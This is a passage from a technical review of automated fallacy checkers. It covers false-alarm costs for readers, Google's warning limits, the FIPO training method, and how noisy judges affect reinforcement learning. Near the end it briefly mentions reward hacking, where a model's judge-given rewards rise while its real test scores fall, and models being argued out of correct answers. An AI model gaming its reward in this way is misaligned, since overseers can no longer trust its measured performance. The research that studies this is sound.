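If a reader accepts 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, the tuned Llama's ratio rises from 0.55 to 2.2. If the reader accepts 80% of both, it stays at 0.55, just as it would if the reader accepted every flag. The formula leaves out the time spent on flags that the reader rejects.

Other studies that Lim and colleagues cite suggest that b can be high. In one, people tended to adopt an AI system's credibility labels on posts even when their own judgment had been right and the system was wrong. In another, people who used an AI tool to check claims tended to trust it even when its predictions were wrong.

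Their own study had 18 participants, who each commented on Reddit posts with the extension and without it. Each post was 300 to 350 words long and had four highlights. Participants had 15 minutes to choose the two most dubious passages and write a message about each for future readers. They started an average of 4.06 web searches with the extension and 2.89 without it, but the instructions for the task with the extension told them to use its search feature. They rated their mental effort slightly lower with the extension, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

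Thirteen participants were sceptical of the advertised 84%, and only one said it increased their trust. Scepticism should lower b, but it may also lower a, because a reader who ignores most flags also ignores correct ones. Some participants gradually stopped using features they found inaccurate. But three thought they had dismissed a passage as false because the tool had found a fallacy in it, although a badly argued claim can still be true. Lim and colleagues don't report how often participants accepted right and wrong flags, so a and b remain unknown for this tool. The participants had also been told to be critical, unlike most people reading Reddit.

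Some participants objected to the flags themselves. One asked why a tool should comment on an author who was only giving an opinion. Lim and colleagues compare this objection to findings that people see warning labels as censorship. Correct flags can provoke the same reaction, so raising the threshold would reduce it only by showing fewer flags.

### What readers notice without help

A correct flag is useful only if the reader would otherwise have missed the fallacy. Chen and colleagues tested how often people miss fallacies by showing crowd workers 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites and 800 versions that language models had made more emotional. Three workers judged each argument, choosing one of five fallacy types or "none". In their combined answers, they labeled about 91% of the original arguments and about 86% of the emotional ones as fallacious. They were much worse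 at naming the type, with an F1 of 0.563 on the originals and a score about 14.5% lower, in relative terms, on the emotional versions. For three of the four models that wrote the emotional versions, replacing words with more loaded ones lowered F1 the most.

These percentages are true positive rates for people who had been told to look for fallacies. The test included no valid arguments, so someone who called everything fallacious would have scored 100%. People reading for pleasure would probably notice fewer fallacies, especially in longer texts.

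If readers notice a share r of fallacies by themselves, and the checker finds those and the rest equally well, only a fraction 1 − r of its correct flags add anything. The break-even ratio is multiplied by the same fraction. At a base rate of 5%, the tuned Llama's ratio falls from 0.55 to 0.28 if readers notice half the fallacies, and to 0.05 if they notice 91%. Operators can keep more of a checker's value by concentrating on fallacies that readers miss. Lim and colleagues suggest something similar, since a questionable cause is easier to overlook than personal attacks and emotional appeals, which are often obvious.

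### Google's limits for warnings to programmers

Programmers have long worked with fallible warnings from static analysis tools, which search code for likely bugs without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes several failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use one such tool, FindBugs. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. A later version posted warnings in code review, where colleagues check each change before it is added to the codebase. Google dropped it partly because unhelpful warnings had made developers lose confidence in it.

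Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action in response, so a correct warning counts as one if nobody understands it, while a mistaken warning that leads to clearer code does not. Google allows up to 10% effective false positives among the advisory warnings shown in code review, but none among checks that stop code from compiling, since those should never block correct code.

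Google's 10% limit applies to the share of warnings that are wrong, not to the false-positive rate, so a fallacy checker that met it would need a precision of at least 90%. With a TPR of 98.0% and a base rate of 5%, its FPR could be no higher than about 0.57%, a sixteenth of the tuned Llama's. At 90% precision, the checker would make nine correct flags for each wrong one, so it would be worth using even if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss. We used that ratio earlier as an example for a strict gate, but Google applies a limit this demanding to advice.

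A false alarm takes a moment to dismiss, and it also makes people less likely to read the next warning. According to a 2019 blog post about *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, a paper on the commercial bug-finder Coverity, and of the same name, the company aimed to keep false positives below 20% because programmers don't want to search through many wrong warnings for the real bugs. Sadowski and colleagues say that the first author chose their 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and matches the limits at other companies. Neither limit comes from an experiment that varied the share of false alarms.

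Code review warnings are an imperfect comparison for fallacy flags. Google's reviewers usually withhold approval until the programmer has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones, so a wrong warning can cause more work than a highlight that a reader scrolls past. But a programmer can often check a warning by testing the code, while a reader may need an hour of research to find out whether a claim falls within an expert's field. The comparison is good evidence that false alarms matter even when a tool only gives advice, but much weaker evidence for any particular limit on them.

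Google's method of tracking complaints would be easier to copy. Each warning in code review has a "Please fix" and a "Not useful" button, and the team disables an analysis tool when its ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%. Across all tools, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. The ratio leaves out warnings that everyone ignored, so it probably understates how often warnings are unhelpful. With fallacies, people may also click "Not useful" because they agree with the author of the flagged text, so the operator should have someone check a sample of the complaints.

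Some complaints are better fixed by rewording the message than by raising the threshold. One check warned programmers that they had passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week someone reported the warning as wrong, but it was correct every time. The programmers hadn't realised that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the complaints stopped when the team added this to the message.

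Timing can matter even more. According to TechBeacon, a trade publication, Facebook's developers fixed almost none of the errors found by a tool called Infer, even after its makers had checked that the results were relevant. When the same analysis appeared in code review, developers fixed over 70%. This suggests that writers will get more use from a note while drafting than from a list of fallacies after they publish.

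### A page of 40 arguments

Suppose a web page has 40 arguments, 2 of them fallacious, and the checker has the tuned Llama's TPR of 98.0% and FPR of 9.3%. On average, it will raise about 2 correct flags (2 × 0.98) and 3.5 wrong ones (38 × 0.093). A page of 40 valid arguments would still get 3.7 flags on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 98%. Readers who see a few flags therefore can't conclude that a page is badly argued.

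The table compares several ways of showing the flags, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 4. The stricter setting is an invented example with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| Design | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Misses | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Measured setting | 1.96 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| Stricter threshold | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
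| At most two flags, perfect ranking | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| At most two flags, random ranking | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Strong and mild wording | 1.96 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

The stricter threshold produces about 0.56 fewer correct flags per page and 2.8 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a false alarm is more than a fifth as bad as a miss. About 35% of the remaining flags would still be wrong. Meeting Google's limit with the same TPR would require an FPR of about 0.4%, or one wrong flag every six pages.

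It also leaves more fallacies unmarked. One of Lim and colleagues' participants worried that people would assume everything outside the highlights was accurate. This is the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues described in 2020. When some items carry warnings, people find the unmarked ones more believable. Lim and colleagues raised it as a risk but didn't measure it.

Readers can reasonably be somewhat more confident in arguments that the checker leaves unmarked. On the example page, 5% of all arguments are fallacious, compared with 0.1% of unmarked arguments at the measured setting and 1.6% at the stricter one. But a missing flag is not evidence about things the checker never examined, such as whether the premises are true. Iffy-Or-Not doesn't look for hasty generalisations, so a page without highlights could still contain many of them. A tool can reduce the risk of misreading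 by showing a list of what it checks for beside its results. Lim and colleagues suggest moving the results to the end of the text and showing the highlights only on request, though they warn that people who have already formed an opinion may resist correction.

A limit of two flags per page controls how often the checker interrupts readers, but how much it helps depends on how well the scores rank the arguments. If both fallacies on a page score highest, nearly all the false alarms disappear. If the scores don't rank the flagged arguments usefully, the limit hides more than half of the correct flags and is much worse than showing every flag. A retrained classifier like Singh's, whose scores are bunched near certainty, could be closer to the second case. The limit also needs a minimum score, because otherwise the checker would flag two arguments on every page, even those without fallacies.

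Graded wording keeps all the flags but words some of them less strongly. Arguments that pass the stricter threshold could get the label "likely fallacy", and the other flagged arguments "worth a second look". About 65% of the strong flags would be right, but only 17% of the mild ones. The cost of 2.0 in the table assumes that a mild false alarm does 0.4 times as much harm as a strong one, and that readers take correct mild flags as seriously as correct strong ones. If only half of the correct mild flags had any effect, the cost would be about 3.2, the same as for the stricter threshold alone.

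The difference also has to be visible at a glance. Iffy-Or-Not's users could hover over a highlight to see an explanation, but few did during the task, and they generally treated highlighted text as suspect without distinguishing the fallacies. They may have skipped the explanations because they had already seen the definitions. Even so, a cautious phrase shown only in a pop-up probably won't do much to stop readers from treating highlighted text as suspect.

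### Asking a critical question

A tool can also show a question and leave the verdict to the reader. For the climatologist's claim about hotter summers, it might ask whether the person cited is an expert on climate. The reader can answer yes and move on, perhaps with more confidence in the argument. For the talk-show host, the answer is no, and the reader can see that the argument relies on someone without that expertise.

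This approach suits the classifiers in the Scheme Foils audit, which recognised argumentation schemes well but often couldn't distinguish correct uses from incorrect ones. Such a classifier only has to recognise an appeal to expert opinion to select the right question. LogicLens's Discord bot does something similar when it points out the premise an argument depends on. In the home page's example, a user proposes a civics test for voters, and the bot replies that this assumes civics knowledge leads to better political judgement.

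Lim and colleagues found that people reacted better to questions than to highlights. Of the 18 participants, seven had purely positive views of the feature with questions and two had purely negative views. For the highlights, three had purely positive views and four had purely negative views. But readers can still take a question as an accusation. When the extension asked whether an author's tone was respectful, one participant concluded that the passage was definitely a stereotype and said so in their message. A neutral question about the evidence would be safer.

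Questions also take time, and a tool that shows one for every appeal to an expert will interrupt readers far more often than one that flags only suspected fallacies. One participant complained that the extension kept giving them more questions when they wanted answers. An operator may therefore still need a threshold or a limit on the number of questions per page.

In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that flags don't teach people to recognise fallacies for themselves. Their alternative is LFTutor, a program that discusses a fallacious text with the user over several turns. It first asks for missing evidence, then challenges the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, and argues against the user's position only once the argument is complete. Twenty people tried it and rated it above ordinary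 language models, but their ratings don't show whether they got better at spotting fallacies. However, one Iffy-Or-Not user reported learning from repeated highlights and expected eventually not to need the tool. If such learning is common, wrong highlights do further harm, because readers who learn from them will see fallacies in sound arguments even when the tool is switched off.

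## FIPO: a training method that penalises fallacies

A reader can ignore a wrong flag, but a penalty in training changes the model itself and so affects everything it writes afterwards. Fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO) is a method for training language models to write arguments with fewer fallacies. Mouchel and colleagues first posted it in 2024 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025. (An unrelated method in *FIPO* (2026), Future-KL Influenced Policy Optimization, has the same abbreviation but aims to make models reason at greater length.)

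### From short arguments to labelled pairs

Mouchel and colleagues first fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, on ExplaGraphs. This dataset pairs each topic with a stance and an argument, usually 5 to 20 words long. For the topic "Urbanization is terrible for the planet", the supporting argument is that urbanisation increases pollution.

ChatGPT then wrote four fallacious counterparts to each valid argument, 7,872 in all. Each prompt named one of 13 fallacy types, defined it and gave examples. For the urbanisation topic, ChatGPT wrote a false dilemma, in which we either keep urbanising and destroy the planet or stop and hold back the economy. Some of the types overlap. "Ad hominem" and "fallacy of credibility", for example, both cover attacks on the speaker.

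Each fallacious argument is paired with the valid one on the same topic and labelled with the fallacy type requested in the prompt, so FIPO learns from labels fixed in advance. No checker scores the model's own arguments during training, so there is no threshold to set.

The two arguments in a pair can differ in more than their reasoning. In the urbanisation pair, the valid argument is three words long and the fallacious one is a 16-word "either/or" sentence. A model could learn to prefer the valid one because it is short and plain. The pairs that Singh later used to retrain a checker were meant to avoid this by keeping most of the wording the same.

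### The loss

Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. FIPO's loss has two parts:

L_FIPO = L_CPO + λ·L_CLF

L_CPO = −E[log σ(β·log π(y_w) − β·log π(y_l)) + log π(y_w)]

L_CLF = −E[w_0·log P_0(y_w) + w_k·log P_k(y_l)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | The average over all the pairs |
| y_w, y_l | The valid and the fallacious argument in a pair |
| π(y) | The probability that the model writes argument y, given the topic and stance |
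| σ | The logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| β | A constant that scales the comparison between the two arguments, set to 0.1 |
| k | The type of the fallacious argument, from 1 to 13 (0 means "not a fallacy") |
| P_0(y), P_k(y) | The probability that an added classifier gives to label 0 or label k for argument y |
| w_0, w_k | The weights of the "not a fallacy" label and of fallacy type k |
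| λ | The weight of L_CLF relative to L_CPO, set to 0.3 |

L_CPO comes from an existing method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO). Its first term falls as the valid argument becomes more probable relative to the fallacious one. The second falls as the valid argument's own probability rises, which keeps the model close to the examples it should imitate.

FIPO adds the loss term L_CLF. A small classifier takes the model's internal state at the end of an argument and assigns a probability to each of the 14 labels. L_CLF is high when the correct label gets a low probability. This trains the model to recognise fallacies in arguments it is given, which is a different task from avoiding them in its own writing. It can affect the writing only because both tasks use the same underlying model.

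λ is the nearest thing to a threshold in FIPO, because it controls how much the fallacy labels affect training. Mouchel and colleagues tried three values. At 0.1 the extra loss barely reduced fallacies, and at 0.6 it reduced them but made the arguments worse overall, so they chose 0.3.

### How much an error on a valid argument counts

The weights make some classification errors count more than others. For each fallacy type k, w_k is the share of pairs with that type. The weight for valid arguments, w_0, equals the smallest of these shares. Mouchel and colleagues chose this value so that training would focus on fallacious arguments.

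Suppose there were only three types, making up 60%, 30% and 10% of the pairs, and the classifier gave the correct label a probability of only 0.2 for one argument of each type. Before weighting, each mistake would add −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss.

| Argument | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation (60% of pairs) | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| False cause (30%) | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Ad hominem (10%) | 0.1 | 0.16 |
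| Valid argument | 0.1 | 0.16 |

The mistake on the valid argument counts a sixth as much as the one on the faulty generalisation. Across all the fallacious arguments in this example, the average weight is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.46. A mistake on a valid argument therefore counts about 0.22 times as much as the same mistake on an average fallacious one.

In the real data, faulty generalisations make up 18% of the pairs. The rarest type seems to have 194 examples, or about 2.5%, since Mouchel and colleagues kept 194 examples of each type when they built a balanced version. A mistake on a valid argument therefore counts about a seventh as much as one on a faulty generalisation.

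These weights work like the error costs in the cost rule. If an argument could only be valid or a faulty generalisation, a classifier that minimised this loss would favour "faulty generalisation" whenever its true probability exceeded w_0/(w_0 + w_k), or about 0.12. For the rarest fallacy type, the threshold would be 0.5. These thresholds follow from how often each fallacy appears in the data, not from how much harm each error does.

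Weighting by frequency also counts frequency twice. Faulty generalisations are about seven times as common as the rarest type, so they already contribute about seven times as many terms to the loss. Each term then has about seven times the weight, so their total contribution is about 50 times as large. This weighting makes sense if the goal is to remove as many fallacies as possible, but not if a rare fallacy, such as a personal attack, does more harm than a common one.

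Mouchel and colleagues tested the weights by removing them. For Llama-2, 29% of arguments were then flagged as fallacious, compared with 17% for FIPO and 28% for CPO alone, so the extra classifier seems to have helped only when the weights were used. But no weight exceeds 0.18, so removing them also makes L_CLF much larger relative to L_CPO, and Mouchel and colleagues don't report changing λ to compensate. They also trained on equal numbers of each fallacy type, which gave a rate of 37.5%. That version had only 2,522 pairs, about a third of the full set, so the smaller dataset may explain some of the increase.

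### The comparison method with a live reward model

Mouchel and colleagues compared FIPO with four other ways of training on the pairs. CPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) train the model directly on the labelled arguments. Only proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a separate reward model, which scores new arguments that the model writes during training.

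The reward model, a version of the small language model Electra, was trained to tell the valid arguments from ChatGPT's fallacies and did so with an accuracy above 95%. PPO used the reward model's raw scores as rewards without turning them into flags, so it had no threshold either. A valid argument that resembled a fallacy would receive a lower reward than one that didn't.

The reward model's 95% accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of its false-positive rate on other data. The valid arguments all came from ExplaGraphs and the fallacious ones all came from ChatGPT, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source.

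### What changed in the models' arguments

GPT-4 judged one argument from each model on each of 400 test topics. For Llama-2, it also judged arguments on 100 topics from Debatepedia, a debate website not used in the training. The table shows the percentage of arguments that GPT-4 flagged.

| Training | Llama-2 | Mistral | Llama-2 on Debatepedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.5% | 32.5% | 58% |
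| DPO | 31% | 33.75% | 61% |
| PPO | 26% | 29% | 52% |
| CPO | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| KTO | 27.75% | 27.75% | 44% |
| FIPO | **17%** | **19.5%** | 45% |

FIPO cut the flag rate by half for Llama-2 and by two-fifths for Mistral. With 400 arguments from each model, drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. For Llama-2, the 95% interval for the drop is about 12 to 23 percentage points. In the preliminary study, the prompt with definitions gave similar rates without any training (21% and 18%), though on a different number of topics.

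The whole improvement came from a drop in faulty generalisations. They fell from 27.5% to 7% of Llama-2's arguments, while all other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%. In Mistral's arguments, they fell from 23% to 9.5%, and the other fallacies hardly changed. This is roughly what the design should produce, because faulty generalisation has the largest weight in the loss.

On the Debatepedia topics, however, GPT-4 found 17 faulty generalisations in the 100 arguments from the fine-tuned model and 18 in FIPO's. If they had fallen as steeply as on the original topics, about four would have remained. FIPO's total was lower mostly because irrelevant arguments fell from 12 to none, though appeals to emotion rose from 7 to 12. The overall fall in the share of arguments with a fallacy, from 58% to 45%, could also be chance, because its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 27 percentage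 points. The paper's text gives 55% for FIPO and 56% for KTO, but these are the shares without a fallacy.

Crowd workers compared 200 arguments from each trained Llama-2 model with arguments from the model that had only been fine-tuned. They preferred FIPO's argument 46% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23% of the time, and the rest were ties. CPO's arguments won slightly more often (50.3%) but also lost more often (40.3%). GPT-4 preferred FIPO's arguments to the fine-tuned model's by 63.5% to 33%. These results suggest that FIPO didn't lower the flag rate by making the arguments worse. They don't show that it removed fallacies, because workers were told to choose the argument that addressed the topic and stance most clearly.

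### Fewer fallacies or fewer flags

The fallacy rates are GPT-4's flag rates, so they depend on its errors. Lim (2024), in *Evaluation of an LLM in Identifying Logical Fallacies*, measured GPT-4's accuracy at 79%, or 90% after excluding invalid and unidentified cases. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 averaged 87.7% accuracy on single steps of reasoning. None of these figures measures how often GPT-4 flags valid arguments like the ones these models wrote.

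Mouchel and colleagues had three crowd workers check each of GPT-4's answers. Majority agreement was 95.5%, but the reported kappa of 0.64 means that two workers gave the same vote only 82% of the time, so about a quarter of the answers had one dissenter. In an earlier round, when workers had to choose a label themselves, at least two of the three chose the same one for only 47% of 200 arguments, so agreeing with an answer is evidently much easier than reaching it independently.

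The researchers also labelled 200 arguments themselves. They found irrelevant arguments more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 often labelled arguments as faulty generalisations that the researchers had labelled as false causes. Some of the fall in faulty generalisations may therefore be a fall in other arguments that GPT-4 tends to put in that category.

It is even possible to reproduce the headline result without any fall in real fallacies. Suppose that 10% of Llama-2's arguments are fallacious both before and after FIPO, and that GPT-4 catches 98% of these. A flag rate of 34.5% then requires a false-positive rate of about 27%, and a flag rate of 17% requires one of 8%. The model would only have to replace valid arguments that look like generalisations with valid arguments that don't. A false-positive rate of 27% is plausible for this kind of prompt, which asks GPT-4 to name a type or answer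 "none". In the small test by Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, GPT-4 flagged five of seven valid arguments under a similar prompt. (The 10% and 98% are assumptions, and the true explanation may well be a mixture.)

FIPO's training data include no valid arguments chosen to use the same scheme as a fallacy, so a model could lower its loss by treating the scheme itself as the fault. Singh and colleagues found a related weakness in their CoCoLoFa classifier. When it misclassified a fallacy, it output "none" 76.9% of the time and another fallacy type 23.1% of the time, so it was better at naming types than at deciding whether an argument was fallacious. L_CLF rewards both skills but gives little weight to recognising that an argument is valid.

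One easy check would be to run GPT-4's prompt on the original ExplaGraphs arguments. Mouchel and colleagues assumed that these contain no fallacies, and list this assumption as a limitation. If GPT-4 flagged about a third of them, the fine-tuned model's 34.5% might mean only that it had learned to imitate its examples. A more direct test would count good generalisations, such as a claim about warming summers based on sixty years of weather readings. These should still appear after training if FIPO had taught the model to reason better, but would disappear along with the bad ones if it had taught the model to avoid generalising. Labellers would need to judge them without knowing which model wrote each argument, and on topics that allow arguments longer than 20 words.

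### Training signals in later work

FIPO doesn't appear to have a direct successor that uses labelled fallacies to train a model to write better arguments. Singh's pairs train a checker instead. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, wrote 19,492 fallacious arguments but used them only to test whether models could be persuaded to abandon correct answers. On one set of questions, GPT-4 kept its answer through three rounds of appeals to authority only 39.2% of the time. The arguments included invented facts, so some of these failures may reflect trust in false evidence more than susceptibility to the fallacy.

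Several newer projects avoid fallacy labels by rewarding something easier to verify. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest. *ArgGYM* (2026) describes a program that generates formal argumentation problems and checks the answers exactly. Training a 4-billion-parameter model this way more than doubled the share of problems it solved completely, and the gains carried over to tests in ordinary language that state their rules and exceptions explicitly. But on another test, the model almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training. Exact checking removes the judge's errors, but it works only for arguments whose rules someone can write down.

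In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim and earns the highest reward when they lead to the correct verdict. A bad argument for a true claim could therefore earn as much as a good one. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), on scientific argumentation, tries to prevent a similar problem by multiplying parts of the reward, so a correct answer can't score highly unless the reasoning is also deep enough and overlaps enough with the source text, though neither requirement tests directly for fallacies.

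*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes the closest method to a fallacy penalty applied live during training. A judge checks the model's new responses for named faults, and the list of faults grows as training proceeds. In the creative-writing task, "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" joined the list at step 10. Most of the faults concern style more than logic, but a fallacy penalty could work the same way. The judge's false alarms would then directly lower the reward for valid arguments.

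The number of replies such a penalty would affect depends heavily on the judge. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), on training models to argue about moral questions, compares two judges that flagged replies for accepting the user's framing of a problem. A model judging its own replies flagged 5.2% of them, while a 31-billion-parameter judge flagged 54.3%. The larger judge also flagged 97.2% of the replies flagged by the first, so the paper attributes most of the disagreement to a difference in threshold. If every flag carried the same penalty, using the larger judge instead of self-judgement would penalise about ten times as many replies.

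## What wrong penalties do to a model in training

How well a judge's penalties train a model depends on how much more often the judge penalises bad replies than good ones, and on whether its mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn. A judge that penalises ten times as many replies as another may therefore train the model just as well or better.

Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where an automatic checker compares an answer with a reference or runs code against tests. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A fallacy penalty works the same way if an unflagged argument earns 1 and a flagged one earns 0. No published experiment appears to have tried this with a fallacy checker, so the maths and programming results are a guide to which errors matter but not to the size of their effects.

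Papers on training rewards use "false positive" for a bad answer that earns the reward. For a fallacy checker, that is a missed fallacy, or false negative. These papers use "false negative" for a good answer that goes unrewarded, which for the checker is a false alarm, or false positive. Youden's index J is the same under both conventions. In terms of the checker's error rates, valid arguments earn the reward with probability 1 − FPR and fallacious ones with probability 1 − TPR, and the difference is TPR − FPR, which is J.

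### Scoring arguments against each other

GRPO, the usual training method in these experiments, compares several answers to the same prompt. The checker gives each answer a reward r, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

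Suppose a model writes eight arguments on one topic and the checker flags two. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each unflagged argument gets an advantage of +0.58 and each flagged one gets −1.73. If the checker flags only one, that argument gets −2.65. If it flags all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The size of the penalty makes no difference here. If a flag subtracted 10 points instead of 1, the standard deviation would also be ten times as large, so the advantages would stay the same. The size matters only if the reward has another part, such as a score for how persuasive the argument is.

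### Why the sign of J matters

In January 2026, Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), worked out how GRPO behaves when the checker makes random errors. Let p be the probability that the model writes a bad answer to a given prompt, which here is the base rate of fallacies in its own arguments. They found that p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If q is the share of arguments that escape a flag, then q = 1 − FPR − J·p and σ² = q(1 − q).

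On average, a valid argument receives J more reward than a fallacious one, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation, which gives an advantage of J/σ. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because GRPO can compare valid and fallacious arguments only if the model writes both. The other arises because training adjusts an internal score that the model converts into a probability, and a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the score changes.

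Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, fallacies become rarer. If J is zero, p drifts without a trend. If J is below zero, the checker penalises valid arguments more often than fallacious ones, and fallacies come to dominate. As long as J is positive, random errors slow training but don't change its end result. With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

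Readers need much more than this from a checker. At a base rate of 5%, about 94% of the flags from the DeBERTa classifier trained only on CoCoLoFa would be wrong, and most readers would be better off without it. But its J in the 300-argument test was 0.20, so if its errors were random, a model penalised by it would still slowly learn to write fewer fallacies.

The next table compares three checkers from that test. It shows the average gap in advantage between a valid and a fallacious argument in groups of eight, as a percentage of the gap that a perfect checker would produce. (In very large groups the gap is J/σ. For groups of eight, the calculation averages over the number of flags that the other seven arguments might get.)

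| Checker | J | Gap at a base rate of 20% | Gap at a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 0.20 | 18% | 15% |
| DeBERTa, three copies of each pair | 0.69 | 61% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned prompt | 0.89 | 84% | 80% |

J is therefore a fair rough guide to how fast the model learns, although these values come from Reddit arguments and may not hold for a model's own writing. The equation also implies that a model that rarely commits fallacies improves slowly with any checker. With the tuned Llama as the checker, p falls about nine times as fast at a base rate of 20% as at 5%.

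### Random errors in a programming task

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python code. They checked each answer with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. The model wrote eight answers to each of 10,239 problems and went through the set twice, in 1,410 training steps. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them on the first attempt.

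| J | Bad answers penalised | Good answers penalised | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 40% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

A slightly negative J almost destroyed the model's ability, while a J of 0.3 still improved it. All the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

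The two rows with a J of 0.3 seem to suggest that wrongly penalising good answers does less harm than letting bad ones through. Rad and colleagues conclude this for their setting, but it may not hold for fallacies. About 87% of the model's answers were bad at the start, so the checker that penalised 70% of good answers had few good answers to penalise. At that share of bad answers, the average gap in advantage in groups of eight is 0.75 with this checker and 0.60 with the one that never penalised a good answer. If only 5% of answers are bad, the order reverses, with gaps of 0.59 and 0.78. Most arguments are probably valid, so someone training a model to avoid fallacies may have more reason to worry about false alarms than these results suggest. The paper's analysis of late training supports this. Once few bad answers remain, their share falls in proportion to 1/t² if the checker never penalises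 good answers, but only 1/t if it sometimes does.

The rule about J also has exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J leaves more bad answers at that point, so a poor checker affects the final result as well as the speed of training.

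An improvement also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen maths model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and other model families gained little or got worse. A test of a fallacy penalty should therefore include a comparison run that penalises the same share of arguments at random.

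### Varying both kinds of error

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried 25 combinations of the two error rates while training Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. They scored each run by the average share of unit tests the model passed on 90 other problems at the best point in training. The model scored 0.487 before training and averaged 0.900 when trained with a clean reward.

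| Good results wrongly rejected | Bad results wrongly accepted | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.892 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.878 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.869 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

The model tolerated a lot of error, but Plesner and colleagues warn that their sweep can't show whether accepting bad results is worse than rejecting good ones, because of how they added the errors. For each group of answers, they made one random draw to decide whether to turn every pass into a fail, and another to decide whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these changes happened, all the answers got the same reward and the model learned nothing from them. If both happened, the ranking was reversed. With rates of 5% and 50%, in either order, the ranking survives 47.5% of the time, reverses 2.5% of the time and disappears 50% of the time.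 The second and third rows therefore had the same kind of training signal, and the difference between 0.878 and 0.896 is probably chance. Almost every setting also had only one run.

The paper at first recommended favouring precision, meaning the share of rewarded answers that are good. For a fallacy checker, that would be the share of unflagged arguments that are valid. The fuller analysis of the sweep does not support a general preference for either precision or recall.

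The last row shows an improvement that shouldn't occur with J at zero. It came from a separate penalty for answers without usable code, which had no errors, and Plesner and colleagues can't fully separate better formatting from better programming. Developers who combine a fallacy penalty with rewards for clarity or length could similarly give the penalty credit for the whole improvement.

The runs with real judges were less encouraging. When a 30-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704. Both judges accepted more than 90% of good results, but the smaller one accepted more bad ones. In the smaller judge's run, the score on real tests peaked early and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This is weak evidence because each judge had only one run, but random flips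 with a similar error rate would probably not produce that pattern.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the rewards on average. Let ρ0 be the share of bad answers that wrongly earn the reward and ρ1 the share of good answers that wrongly miss it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r with

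(r − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

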